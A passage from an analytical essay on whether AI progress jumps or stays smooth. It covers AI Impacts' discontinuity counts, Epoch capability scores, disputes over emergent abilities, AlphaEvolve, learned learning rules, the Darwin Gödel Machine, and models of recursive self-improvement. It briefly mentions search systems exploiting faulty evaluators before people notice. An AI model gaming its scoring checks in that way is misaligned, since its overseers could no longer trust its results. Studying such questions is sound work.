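Cardon and colleagues also argue that the machine could find the rules only after people had done a great deal of work of a different kind. People had labelled the 1.2 million photographs, and researchers had spent decades designing networks that could learn from them. Similarly, FORTRAN moved human effort from writing machine instructions to writing formulas.

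### One ladder or several histories

Computer scientists often arrange these changes in a single line of progress. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor place them on a "ladder of generality", on which each rung is "a way of computing that is more flexible, and more general" than the one below. The left-hand column of the table lists their rungs, and the right-hand column applies them to the spam filter.

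| Rung | What people might supply to get a spam filter |
|---|---|
| Special-purpose hardware | A machine built only to block spam |
| Programmable computer | A new arrangement of cables or switches |
| Stored-program computer | Written rules, loaded into memory |
| Machine learning | Sorted mail and a choice of features, such as words |
| Deep learning | Sorted mail and the layout of a network |
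| Pretrained models | An existing network and a smaller amount of sorted mail |
| Instruction-tuned models | A description of unwanted mail |

Narayanan and Kapoor's ladder is a good summary of how much work it takes to give a computer a new task. It also offers a middle position between a single great break and none, since each rung can be a real change in method within continuing progress. They don't expect the top rung to be obvious. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their later argument that AGI is not a clear threshold and that AI's effects will depend more on slow adoption than on sudden breakthroughs.

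The ladder is less reliable as history. It places neural networks above support-vector machines, although the Perceptron, a neural network, dates from the 1950s and support-vector machines became popular in the 1990s. It also omits high-level languages, which Brooks considered the most powerful advance in software productivity up to 1986. The stored-program rung combines three sets of ideas that builders adopted separately.

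Michael Mahoney, an influential historian of computing at Princeton, warned against accounts of this kind. He thought computing had grown out of many practices, and that historians should not "prematurely unite its multiple historical sources into a single stream". Businesses, scientists, engineers and logicians all used computers for their own purposes and had their own ideas of what was new. Haigh cites Mahoney's related point that practitioners and historians want a history for different reasons. A computer scientist may want to explain how the field reached its present state, while a historian also wants to know what people at the time were trying to do, including those whose work led nowhere.

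Mahoney warned about hindsight but found his own advice hard to follow. The historian Edgar Daylight complains that Mahoney kept describing computers as versions of Turing's universal machine, whether or not the people who built them thought that way. In 2002 Mahoney called the stored-program computer "in principle a self-programming device". Daylight objects that a universal machine imitates other machines and does not write programs, and that many computers with instructions and data in one memory never run programs that modify themselves. Mahoney's mistake is a reason to be cautious about any neat sequence that ends with the technology of the day.

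### Recognising a break while it is happening

Hindsight is hard to avoid, because a paradigm in Kuhn's sense can be identified only by what others do with it. Contemporary opinion of neural networks and expert systems, for example, was a poor guide to what happened next. In 2000, neural networks had only a small group of believers, and papers on them were being rejected. Expert systems had drawn excited press coverage in the mid-1980s, when the companies building them were growing fast.

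Whether others are copying a method is better evidence of a break, and people can observe it as it happens. By the early 1950s, engineers in several places had built or were building machines on the EDVAC model. After 2012, researchers in speech, translation and other fields also took up deep neural networks. By that standard, deep learning has been a paradigm in Kuhn's sense for years, which supports Karpathy's view that the process of making software has changed. Wide adoption doesn't settle Chollet's question about ability, because a popular method may still be a poor way to learn unfamiliar tasks.

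These cases also give the third camp some support, because old and new methods overlapped for years in all three. IBM's experimental computer had a wired plugboard as well as a stored program, and in 1951 two IBM employees were still praising the speed and flexibility of a calculator that read its instructions from cards. Programmers continued to write some machine code long after FORTRAN, and learned programs still run alongside hand-written ones. But people can adopt a method gradually even if the best system improves suddenly, as the 2012 contest suggests. Only measurements of performance can show how common such sudden improvements are.

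Historians can't supply a base rate for breaks either. They study the stored program because they already know it mattered, and the number of breaks on any list depends on how finely its author divides them. The published record has also become less technical. De Mol and Bullynck (2018), in *Making the history of computing*, recount the computer scientist Donald Knuth's reaction to a 2007 survey of writing on the history of software. By his reading, technical studies made up 68% of the listed works in the first 20 years and none in the last five. Most of the later works were about companies, institutions and users, which makes them less useful for finding out how quickly one programming method replaced another.

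De Mol and Bullynck also quote Mahoney's 1988 prediction that what was truly revolutionary about the computer would become clear only when computing had a proper history. The *First Draft* shows how much the people closest to a change can miss. In it, von Neumann described the form of code that processors still use, but he said very little about how people would write it. He did not foresee compilers, and the idea of software for running other software did not yet exist.

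## How often progress has jumped off its trend

In the 2012 image contest, the winning neural network made far fewer errors than the conventional entries. Whether that was a jump depends on how quickly error rates were already falling. The research group AI Impacts (2015) has made this comparison for many technologies, measuring each advance by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

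### Counting in years of progress

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation. For a record that has been rising by a steady amount each year, it comes to

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly gain − years since the last value

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Where a record has been growing by a steady percentage, the researchers use that growth rate instead. They count a discontinuity as substantial at ten years and large at a hundred, and call it robust if it clearly departs from an established trend rather than from a line through sparse or noisy data.

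Because the formula subtracts the years that have passed, a century without progress followed by a century's worth in one day scores zero. If language models stalled for several years and a new method then brought AI back to the old trend, that jump would also score zero.

The result also depends heavily on the curve researchers fit to the earlier data. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes in general, so it estimated the earlier trend from Royal Navy warships. If their growth was exponential, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

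### What the record contains

By April 2020 the group had examined 37 trends (38 by the count in its tables) and found ten events that were both large and robust, each worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure (Grace, 2020). Another 53 events were smaller or less clear. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. The chance that a trend had one in any given year was about 0.1%.

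Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the earlier rate, those 11 additional doublings would have taken about 5,500 years. AI Impacts puts the jump at about 7,000 years. It found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, although its evidence on cost is weak.

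The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, followed more gradual progress. The plane averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners, centuries ahead of the trend. But the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the record-holding liner averaged in 1909. It had no effect on the transatlantic record because it couldn't fly far enough. Once planes could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so, the record reflected 16 years of gains in speed all at once.

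Some jumps mark the start of faster progress. Superconductors lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, and researchers want ones that work at higher temperatures. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record to more than 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend. The average yearly gain then rose from 0.41 kelvin to 5.7. Grace counts 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but a jump is probably a reason to consider that the old rate may have ended too.

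The record gives some support to Christiano's idea that progress is smoothest in whatever people are working to improve. AI Impacts separated measures of a product's overall performance from measures of single features, such as the size of a ship. Of the 16 feature trends, 11 had a jump of more than a century's worth of progress, while none of the six performance trends did. Six trends is a small sample, but if performance trends jumped as often as the whole collection (39%), there would be only about a 5% chance of finding no jumps among them.

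Two of the trends came from AI, and neither had a ten-year jump. The 2012 image network was a few years ahead of the trend, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results for comparison. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend, in 2008, stood out.

### From a collection to a base rate

These figures overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts searched for them. It gathered about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, offered a reward for more, and favoured measures that seemed likely to show a discontinuity. It therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound on their frequency.

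A later estimate started from 50 technologies on a general Wikipedia list, which presumably wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. After reading briefly about each, the forecaster judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 12 of them big, and guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' tests. That gives about 4 in 50, or 8%. The guess of a third seems reasonable, because AI Impacts had already examined eight of the technologies on the list and found large, robust jumps in three. But the estimate still rests on one person's quick judgement.

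Both figures are hard to apply to AI because AI could count as a broad field or a single technology, and a broad field has more chances of a jump somewhere. A smooth trend can also surprise people who aren't following it. European ships grew gradually over centuries, but people elsewhere who hadn't seen the smaller ones encountered large ships suddenly.

### The first reasoning models

AI now has a longer record of its own. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index began with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from models tested on several of them, then finds the score that best fits each model's results. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and OpenAI's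 GPT-5 at 150.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason step by step before answering. This is the most recent advance on Alexander's list, so it makes a good test of whether a new method produces a jump. Epoch's table of September 2026 gives these scores:

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
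| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 |

Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score rose 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. At that rate, the next 5.8 points would have taken 1.9 years, but o1-preview reached that score 0.2 years later, a discontinuity of about 1.7 years. OpenAI's smaller o1-mini, released the same day, scored slightly higher, which makes the discontinuity 2.0 years.

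That is a real step, but a ten-year discontinuity would have required a score of about 161, which no model reached until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. In less than two years, the best score rose as much as it would have in ten years at the old rate, but it did so through 12 successive records.

The figure of 1.7 years is rough. Epoch gives GPT-4 a 90% range of 120.8 to 130.1, so the earlier rate could have been anywhere from about seven points a year to zero. Epoch also refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. The website Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, showed GPT-4 at 122 in November 2026. If o1-preview's score has stayed about the same, that lower score alone doubles the earlier rate and shrinks the step to about eight months. Starting the trend earlier also shrinks the step. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose by 8.3 points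 a year between December 2021 and April 2024, and at that rate the step was worth only about half a year.

### A steeper slope

The same analysis found a larger and more lasting change. Epoch fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of 17 record-setting models. The best-fitting date for the join was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. Epoch's 90% range for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 times to 3.1 times, but two lines still fitted clearly better than one. The steeper slope adds an extra 7 points a year, which exceeds the whole o1-preview step within ten months.

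April 2024 is an awkward date for anyone who credits reasoning models, since they arrived five months later. The method may explain the gap. Epoch required the two lines to meet, so its fit could not show a sudden step. Suppose scores really jumped in September and then rose faster. The later line, extended backwards, would cross the earlier one some time before the jump:

time before the jump = size of jump / difference between the slopes

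With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5, a jump of about 3 points is enough to move the crossing from September back to April.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed this restriction. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier scores on four measures of AI progress and checked how well each curve predicted later scores. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Scores for reasoning models showed a one-off jump and also rose two to three times as fast. Epoch's September 2026 table gives rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. This pattern resembles the superconductor case, but the jump is much smaller.

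The cause is less certain than the speed-up. Around the same time, developers also began using much more computing power when models answer questions, and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good results. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the scores nearly as well, so the acceleration may have been gradual.

The acceleration may not be general either. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where Karpathy's rule about verification would lead us to expect fast progress. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier results for it, which makes a change hard to detect.

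Globaia reports that the index had reached 174 by November 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier, or about 19 points a year. Globaia also reports an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data. On Anthropic's version of the index, its models gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year since. METR's rough guess is that AI's help with research accounts for most of this speed-up. When METR included other companies' models, it found a smaller speed-up, of 1.4 times. METR cannot yet tell from its data whether this is a one-time jump or a process in which each gain speeds up the next.

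A ten-year threshold is nearly useless when progress is this fast. At 14 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would be 140 points, nearly three times the whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2. AI Impacts wouldn't list a two-year jump, though it would be 28 points, more than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The third camp is right that AI's record contains no large discontinuity, but smaller jumps could still matter a great deal.

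### One invention inside a smooth curve

Benchmark scores rise with both better methods and more computing power. To separate the two, researchers estimate how much less computing power a new method needs to match an old one. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the methods for training language models had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which inventions produced that gain.

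Researchers trained small language models and removed improvements one at a time. Most of the changes cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The whole set, including the switch from an older kind of network called an LSTM to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

A factor of 7.9 is a long way from 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues found much of the difference when they varied the size of the models. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a modern transformer, but to reach a better level it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. They extended the curves to a computing budget typical of notable models in 2023, far below that of the very largest, and estimated three contributions:

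- the switch to an early form of transformer: 352 times
- a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training text, which developers adopted after 2022: 3.7 times
- everything else they included: 2.6 times

Together these come to about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide up the credit is by logarithms:

transformer's share = log 352 / log 3,360 = 72%

Hanson expected progress to consist of many small contributions, but this history is much lumpier. Estimates of efficiency over time still look fairly smooth, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in computing is much of the reason. The computing used to train notable models has grown about fourfold each year, and this growth widens the transformer's lead over the LSTM by about 63% a year, even without any new invention. Someone who compares each new model with an LSTM will therefore measure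 rapid progress in methods, even though comparing the same models with an ordinary transformer may show none.

Christiano's view that scaling curves hadn't jumped when the transformer arrived was roughly right at small scale. But if Gundlach and colleagues are correct, the transformer's curve was steeper, so its modest advantage in small experiments became much larger as scale increased. The transformer seems to have been a mild example of the kind of method Yudkowsky worried about, which looks unremarkable at first and then improves faster than its rivals. A laboratory that tests ideas only on small models could easily miss such a method because it would see little of the benefit.

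The estimate of 352 is much less certain than the small-scale results. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the 2023 budget was about a million times as large as the smallest one used to fit the curves. Extrapolating that far turns a slight error in the slope into a large error in the estimate. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

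The total of 22,000 is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues' figure is lower by a factor of 6.5, and the gap might reflect better training data or many small inventions that they didn't test. They also cite an argument that the original estimate was about ten times too high, which would leave no gap to explain. Their analysis ends in 2023, before reasoning models.

### Leaps that come from the scoring

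The 1919 flight had to cross the whole ocean to break the record. Many benchmarks have a similar threshold because they give no credit for an answer that is almost right.

If a model has to produce ten symbols in a row, and its chance of getting each one right doesn't depend on the others, its chance of getting all ten right is its accuracy on a single symbol, raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each symbol | Chance of ten correct in a row |
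|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

Accuracy rises by 15 points at each step, but the benchmark score stays near zero and then rises sharply. If the rows were successive years, the last score would be about eight years ahead of a straight line through the first three. It would be slightly behind an exponential curve, because the score had been growing about tenfold a year and then grew less than sixfold. Whether the last score counts as a jump therefore depends on the choice of curve, as it did with the Great Eastern.

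This calculation is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the version with 13 billion weights scored much higher. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases. If they were right, developers might not know what a larger model could do until they had trained it.

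Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic answers, based on how many symbols were wrong, the sudden leaps became steady improvement. They also used larger sets of questions, which showed that the small models had been doing better than chance. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence came from two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the right option above all the others. They also made emergent abilities appear in image networks by choosing a harsh enough rule.

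Wei and colleagues had already accepted that exact matching could disguise gradual gains, but they thought this explanation was incomplete because leaps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single symbol. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues later found some support for this view in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On several tests, models performed at chance level until their prediction error fell below a certain point, and then began to improve. The pattern remained when the researchers used scores that gave partial credit.

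So scoring explains many of the leaps but probably not all of them. Nanda and colleagues' clock-adding network suggests how both sides could be partly right. Its accuracy on new sums rose abruptly, and this was a real change in what it could do. But when the researchers measured the trigonometric method inside the network, they found that it had been developing gradually before then, which ordinary tests had missed.

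A leap produced by the scoring rule can still matter. A telephone number with nine correct digits out of ten won't reach the right person, so a user may reasonably care only about exact matches. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding mainly helps forecasters, who can follow the smooth measure and work out when it will cross the threshold. Grace makes a similar point about intercontinental missiles. An unpowered missile can cross the Atlantic only if it starts out extremely fast, so anyone watching rockets improve in the 1950s could have predicted a huge jump in the speed record.

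With AI, the threshold is often harder to find. Charlie Snell and colleagues made some progress in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when it would appear without the extra training. At best, this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing. The computing used to train notable models grows by about that much in a year, so the method would give about a year's warning at most.

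The same arithmetic applies to long jobs. If a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs, and one that is right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. Real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so these figures are illustrative. But they show how a programmer like Karpathy could experience a "stark transition" in late 2025 while the best score on Epoch's index rose by only two or three points at a time.

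## What systems that search for or rewrite programs have achieved

People found nearly all of the efficiency improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured. If AI systems begin to find such improvements themselves, each better system could help find the next one. Several systems already do part of this work. People make most of the decisions when they use Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, while other systems revise a network's learning rule or edit their own code.

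### Searching for programs with AlphaEvolve

A person gives AlphaEvolve a written description of a problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and scores it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows:

1. The system takes some programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
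2. An LLM proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, and the loop starts again.

The database also keeps a variety of programs, such as the best one of each length, so that the search doesn't end up with near copies of a single idea.

Conrad's search for spam patterns had the same structure but changed text blindly. An LLM's changes usually make sense as code, so far fewer are wasted. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code with thousands of proposals, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions to evolve functions of 10 to 20 lines. Unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve also works better with a stronger LLM, so progress in language models now improves the search.

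Novikov and colleagues, who introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. In the most famous case, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. Large matrices can be split into smaller ones repeatedly, so the difference grows with size. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix needs five rounds of splitting, so the new method uses about 10% fewer multiplications (48⁵ instead of 49⁵).

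Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several, and sometimes fell short. They illustrate the method with a puzzle about joining 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating any triangles or four-sided loops. An ordinary search adds or removes one line at a time, while AlphaEvolve can change a program that draws the whole figure. This helps because the best figures often have short descriptions.

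In most of these experiments with AlphaEvolve, each candidate program was itself a search method. It had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, so one slow call to an LLM could lead to millions of fast trials. Programs that searched broadly could do well at the start, then give way to programs that made fine adjustments. AlphaEvolve was therefore improving its search methods as well as its answers, but only for the problem it was working on.

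Some of the results were more than numerical improvements. For one problem, AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked in general, a second AI system proved it correct, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. Another construction led the mathematician Terence Tao, a co-author of the study, to write a new paper. On one easy problem, a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap LLM beat the published record, but on a harder problem the cheap model could not produce the most elaborate constructions.

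Google also uses AlphaEvolve on its own systems. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule work in data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. It also made one component of the software that trains Gemini, Google's LLM, 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. In a later update, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve cut the extra data that one of Google's databases writes by 20%, and that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are the companies' own figures.

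The two Gemini figures imply a limit. If the component took a share s of the training time, then

time saved = s × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

so s is about 5%. Even an infinitely fast version would have reduced training time by only 5%. To keep making progress, AlphaEvolve would have to improve one component after another, and some of them will be harder to speed up or to test.

Writing the evaluator can also be difficult. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding constraints they hadn't stated and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both accounts are plausible, because a first version may take an afternoon, and people may notice its faults only after AlphaEvolve has exploited them. Karpathy's rule that machines automate what people can verify applies here too,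 and for some problems people will spend most of their time on verification.

Others have quickly copied the loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. This fits the third camp's expectation that many groups will make similar improvements at about the same time.

### A learned learning rule

AlphaEvolve searches for programs, but the LLM that proposes them learned by methods that people designed. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to automate the design of a learning method in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025).

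In reinforcement learning, a rule turns rewards into changes to a network's weights. A simple rule makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. Researchers had spent decades refining such rules by hand. Oh and colleagues replaced the rule with a second network, which took in an agent's actions, predictions and rewards and calculated how the agent's outputs should change.

Many agents played games and learned from the second network's instructions, while an outer program trained that network. The program calculated how small changes to the network's weights would have affected the agents' rewards, then adjusted the weights by gradient descent. The researchers assigned no meaning to some of the agents' predictions, so that training could determine how they were used.

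The rule developed on 57 Atari games produced better players of those games than the leading hand-designed rules did. It also outperformed the hand-designed rules on ProcGen, a collection of games not used to develop it. Rules trained on a larger and more varied set of games did better still.

This result is more relevant to Chollet's question than a record in mathematics, because he locates intelligence in the process that produces skill, and a rule that works on new games improves that process. But finding the rule took a vast amount of play, and by his formula a finished rule counts as knowledge built into each new agent. The result shows that a machine can discover a better way to learn, at least in games, but not that it can do so efficiently.

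The improvement also stopped there. The new rule trained agents to play games, and those agents had no part in designing the next rule.

### From proofs to tests

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, which could change any part of itself, including the part that looks for changes. It would start with a goal, its own code, and a set of axioms describing its hardware and surroundings. It would then search for proofs, and would adopt new code only after proving that switching immediately would earn more expected reward than leaving the old code to continue its search. This condition is strict because the old code might later find something even better.

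Such a proof would rule out changes that merely look good, provided the axioms were true. But useful changes rarely come with proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent, an LLM that can read, write and run code. The tool sounds helpful but might hinder a model trained for different tools. Nobody knows how to prove whether such a tool would help.

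Their Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change and measures the result. It starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. In each of 80 rounds, it selects a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The copy then attempts a set of coding tasks and enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is poor.

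On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included editing single lines instead of entire files, and making several attempts at a task and asking another LLM to choose the best. Engineers had used similar techniques, but here no person proposed or wrote the changes.

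Selecting the best of many agents tends to exaggerate the gain, since the winner may have been lucky on the test tasks. The Polyglot results suggest that this happened to some extent. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. The improvement was therefore real but smaller than it appeared during the search, at about 17 points rather than 24.

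The changes also helped on a different benchmark and with a different LLM. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its LLM with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of their SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent with the same LLM. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was weaker. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the original agent's 20.0%.

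Zhang and colleagues tested whether improvements helped to produce further improvements by repeating the experiment with the original agent, rather than its improved successors, making every change. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. In the full system, agents that were better at coding were apparently also better at improving agents. This is the clearest experimental evidence of compounding among these systems, but it shows only that self-editing kept progress going for longer, not that progress sped up. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the best agent still scored below the best commercial ones.

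In another comparison, there was no archive, so each agent could modify only the latest version. This also did worse, because one bad change made all later changes harder. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench had scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

Several successors have tried to remove remaining limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do. The Darwin version relied on the weak assumption that the agent with the best coding score is also the best at making improvements. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. In the Darwin version, people had fixed the archive and the way of choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the newer Hyperagents system can also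 edit the procedure by which it makes changes, and it has improved in several domains.

| System | What the machine can change | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Code for one problem, including ways of searching for an answer | The problem, evaluator, outer loop and LLM |
| DeepMind's learned rule | How agents learn from rewards | The games, rewards, network designs and outer training method |
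| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's tools, instructions and workflow | The benchmark, archive, choice of parents and LLM |
| Gödel machine (theory) | Any of its own code, after a proof | The initial goal, starting code and axioms |

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to the self-revising spam filter imagined earlier, but most of its ability comes from an LLM it can't alter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite the script that trains the LLM, but they did not try this because training such a model takes so much computing.

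### When gains compound

Self-improvement can continue without becoming faster. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays the same. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so twice as much research gets done each month. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Then

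next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 0.5, total research has to double twice for efficiency to double once, so each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much research as the one before. The workforce is only twice as productive, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With r = 2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, and the workforce, again twice as productive, finishes it in about 0.7 times as long.

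| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

If r stayed at 2 forever, efficiency would double infinitely many times in 41 months. No physical system could do that, so r would have to fall at some point, and the formula can't predict when.

An r below 1 doesn't rule out a large change either. In a 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, the researcher Tom Davidson suggested that fully automating AI research might make software progress about ten times as fast. The first doubling of efficiency would then take 1.2 months instead of 12. Even with r = 0.5, the next two would take 2.4 and 4.8 months, so efficiency would rise eightfold in less than nine months, compared with three years at the old pace of one doubling a year. Most people would notice the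 acceleration before it faded.

The formula assumes that AI does all the research, that r is constant, and that research effort grows in proportion to efficiency. The last assumption requires plenty of computing power for experiments, because adding AI researchers achieves little if they are all waiting for the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

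Training can run short of chips as well. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the computing available for training, and

capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

Better algorithms raise capability until A equals T, after which they make no difference until someone adds chips. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale suggests a milder version of this. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were searching at large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for other methods.

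Time is another constraint, as it was in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay before an improvement leads to better research and the growing difficulty of further progress.

### Where the feedback stands in 2026

People still do much of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much extra research each gain in AI ability now produces. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without more human researchers or chips. Ignoring the economic feedback from AI profits to more chips, they give this condition:

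return to research × extra research from a more capable model × extra capability from better software > 1

Each term is an elasticity, a ratio of percentage changes. The first corresponds to r, and they put it at about 1 because software efficiency, research staff and computing for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. For the third term, they estimate from Epoch's capability index that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The loop therefore sustains itself if those 4.5 points double the amount of research, which requires about 15% more research for each point.

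They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9%. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Early in 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI helped at all. The best Claude model in their comparison gained 16 points over roughly this period, and

4^(1/16) = 1.09

At 9% per point, doubling efficiency would increase research by only about 48%. Each doubling would need twice as much research as the last, so the next would take about 16 months instead of 12, and the one after about 22. Companies keep adding people and chips, so progress has not slowed like this.

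Both numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true figure below 9%. But they also think each point has been adding more research than before. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, well above the threshold. It would be 9% again if the gain was only twofold and came during those eight points.

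The threshold may be wrong too. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is that software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of the current rate. But research effort may now be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself seems reasonable, but these figures can't rule out that it does.

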